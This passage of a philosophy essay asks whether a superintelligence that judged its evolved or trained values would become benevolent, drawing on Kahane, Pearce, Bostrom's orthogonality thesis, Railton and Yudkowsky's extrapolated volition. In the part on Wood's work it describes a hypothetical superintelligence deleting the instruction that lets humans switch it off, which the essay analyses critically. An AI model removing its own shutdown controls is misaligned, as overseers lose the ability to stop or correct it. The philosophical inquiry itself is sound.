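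In his earlier paper, he considers whether we could reason from our evolved concern for relatives to concern for everybody. He imagines a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his own garden. A critic tells the man that his garden is nothing special, so to be consistent he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. The comparison does not refute someone who thinks that reason supports benevolence directly, without starting from family feeling, though that person would still need to defend the belief that suffering is bad.

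Kahane concludes that evolutionary origins might discredit none of our values, all of them, or some. Even if they discredit only some, he expects these to include many of our most basic values, which might leave a morality in which pleasure, pain, health and death hardly count. According to the summary in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunking can work only if it leads to scepticism about everything. If Kahane is right, a superintelligence that thoroughly purged itself of evolved values could just as easily become indifferent to suffering as become the kinder mind that people who hope for such a purge usually imagine.

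### Wisdom as a part of intelligence

*The Superwisdom Thesis* is more optimistic because it denies that intelligence can exist without good values. On this view, telling better from worse is part of intelligence. A system can improve itself only if it recognises what would be an improvement, and the same ability to recognise patterns works in geometry, beauty and ethics. The paper concludes that a superintelligence would recognise objective value and could not keep a destructive goal.

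One of the essay's examples is the honeycomb. Hexagonal cells enclose a given area with less wall than squares or triangles do, and any competent mathematician, human or not, would discover this. (The saving over squares is about 7 per cent, not the 15 per cent the essay claims.) However, hexagons are better only for someone who wants to use less wall. A beekeeper and a designer of cramped prisons could both use the result, but neither could use it to decide whether to build.

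To bridge this gap, the essay proposes that things are valuable if they create or sustain complex systems whose parts work together. On this criterion, it would be wrong to turn the living world into computer hardware, because that would destroy complexity that took billions of years to accumulate. But a mind could understand exactly which acts preserve complexity and still have no wish to preserve it. Many species respond protectively to large eyes and round faces, and the essay takes this as a sign that these features have objective value. Street's simpler explanation fits this case well, since animals that responded to such features would have raised more young whether or not the features had value in themselves.

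In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) bases a similar hope on feeling instead of pattern recognition. Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, calls our evolved hostility to outsiders "legacy malware". In a passage that the website Qualia Computing republished as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that egocentrism is a mistake about the world. Each of us experiences life as if it centred on us, he says, because selection favoured creatures that did. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would understand minds from the inside as well as the outside. He compares it to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He says that a mind that felt everyone's pain as its own could not wantonly hurt anyone.

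The word "egocentric" here covers both a belief and a preference. A woman with a toothache who thought hers was the only real pain in the world would be wrong, and understanding other people better would correct her. But she may know that the stranger beside her in the waiting room is in just as much pain, remember exactly what such pain is like, and still want the dentist to see her first. If she felt the stranger's pain herself, she would have a motive to stop feeling it, but she could do that either by giving up her place or by moving to another room.

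A reader of the passage, Gordon Worley, objected that people understand others partly by reusing the machinery they use to understand themselves, and that an artificial mind might not work this way. Another commenter replied that an AI without feelings could take over the world but would not count as full-spectrum. Pearce accepts that a digital machine without feelings might behave cruelly or kindly, and would not care either way. His claim is therefore about full-spectrum superintelligence, and a machine could greatly exceed us in physics, business and persuasion without being full-spectrum.

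### Knowing and being moved

The usual case against both views is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Minor exceptions include a mind too simple to store a complicated goal and one that urgently wants to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

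The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. A man can know that he ought to return a wallet he has found and keep it anyway. Some philosophers answer that he does not fully grasp that he ought to return it, because anyone who did would feel some pull to do so.

Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if they are right. A machine might hold a belief that motivates it to act one way but have a much stronger desire to act another way. Or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring such motivating beliefs. It could predict every moral judgement humans make without making any itself, much as an anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids and go on eating them. Or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

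This argument is about which minds are possible. It counts against the claim that a superintelligence would *necessarily* be benevolent, but we can't use it to predict which minds people will build.

### What would condemn an inherited value

The origin of a value is a fact, and learning a fact can change how an agent pursues what it values. But the agent will delete a terminal value only if another of its values favours doing so, by the same reasoning that made the chess machine keep its gambit.

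*Superintelligence and ethics* (Wood, 2024) describes an anthropologist, Eve, whose hosts sacrifice several children every spring and one year demand her son. She decides that their moral code has no authority over her and may call the police. Wood compares her with a superintelligence called Asimov, which finds an instruction in its own program to let humans switch it off, judges the instruction barbaric and deletes it. Wood concludes that we cannot assume a superintelligence will treat us kindly, since it may judge our ethics as critically as Eve judges her hosts'.

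Both characters need a standard before they can criticise anything. Eve knows more science than her hosts, but she wants her son to live because she loves him, and natural selection explains that love as well as it explains anything. Asimov could regard the instruction as a fault only because it already cared about something that being switched off would prevent. A machine without that concern could have read the same code and left it unchanged.

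An agent might judge its values by their origins. Bostrom allows that an agent can have final goals about its own goals, such as becoming the sort of agent that is motivated by compassion. A machine could have the final goal of holding no value that natural selection produced, which would give it a reason to delete any partiality it had absorbed from human text. It would first have to distinguish its values from flaws in its planning, and it cannot do that from its behaviour alone.

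But this goal also has a source. The machine may have picked it up from philosophers' books, or its developers may have rewarded answers that expressed it. Raters reward what they approve of, so their ratings would have produced the goal whether or not it was correct. If the machine's rule is to discard every value it would hold whether or not the value was correct, it must discard the rule itself, along with honesty, kindness and everything else that training put there. It would then have no values left with which to choose its next action. If the rule applies only to values that came from natural selection, the machine can keep the rule, but it needs some reason to trust the opinions of paid raters more than the feelings of parents.

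### Better-informed selves

One can judge a value by whether it would survive better information, rather than by where it came from. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's full-information theory, what is good for a person is what such a version of her would want her actual self to want.

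On this theory, a value's evolutionary origin matters only as one more fact to know. If the mother would still want to feel a special love for her son after learning all about Hamilton's rule and vividly imagining life without that love, then loving him is good for her.

Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the fully informed adviser may be impossible, or may be someone whose advice we have no reason to take. A woman may need a nun's faith to know what it is like to be a nun, and a love of risk that conflicts with that faith to know what it is like to be a professional gambler. She cannot understand both lives from a single point of view. If she tries them one after the other, each may change her, and she may end up caring about quite different things. A superintelligence could perhaps hold more points of view at once, but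 the better it did this, the less it would resemble the woman it was supposed to advise.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

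Any such procedure involves several corrections, and the result can depend on their order. Suppose somebody scans the mother's brain, and the copy can edit its own values. It gives its love for her children a weight of 6 and impartiality a weight of 5. Its source check deletes any value that natural selection explains, and we can suppose, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer do, that natural selection explains the love but not impartiality. Its conflict check deletes the lower-weighted of any two values that favor different actions.

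| First check | Second check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Source: deletes the love | Conflict: impartiality has no rival, so it stays | Impartiality |
| Conflict: deletes impartiality, because 5 is less than 6 | Source: deletes the love | Neither |

The copy has the same values, facts and two checks in both cases, yet it ends up caring about everyone equally in one and about nobody in the other. It might also first ask whether to run the source check at all. If it cares more about her children than about where its values came from, it will refuse to run that check, and only its love for them will remain after the conflict check.

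Acting only where the results agree would not help, because no value survives in all three cases. The copy could look for the best order, but would have to judge the orders by values that had not yet been through either check. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to follow people's own wishes about how to carry it out, but those wishes would also have to come, at least at first, from people as they are now.
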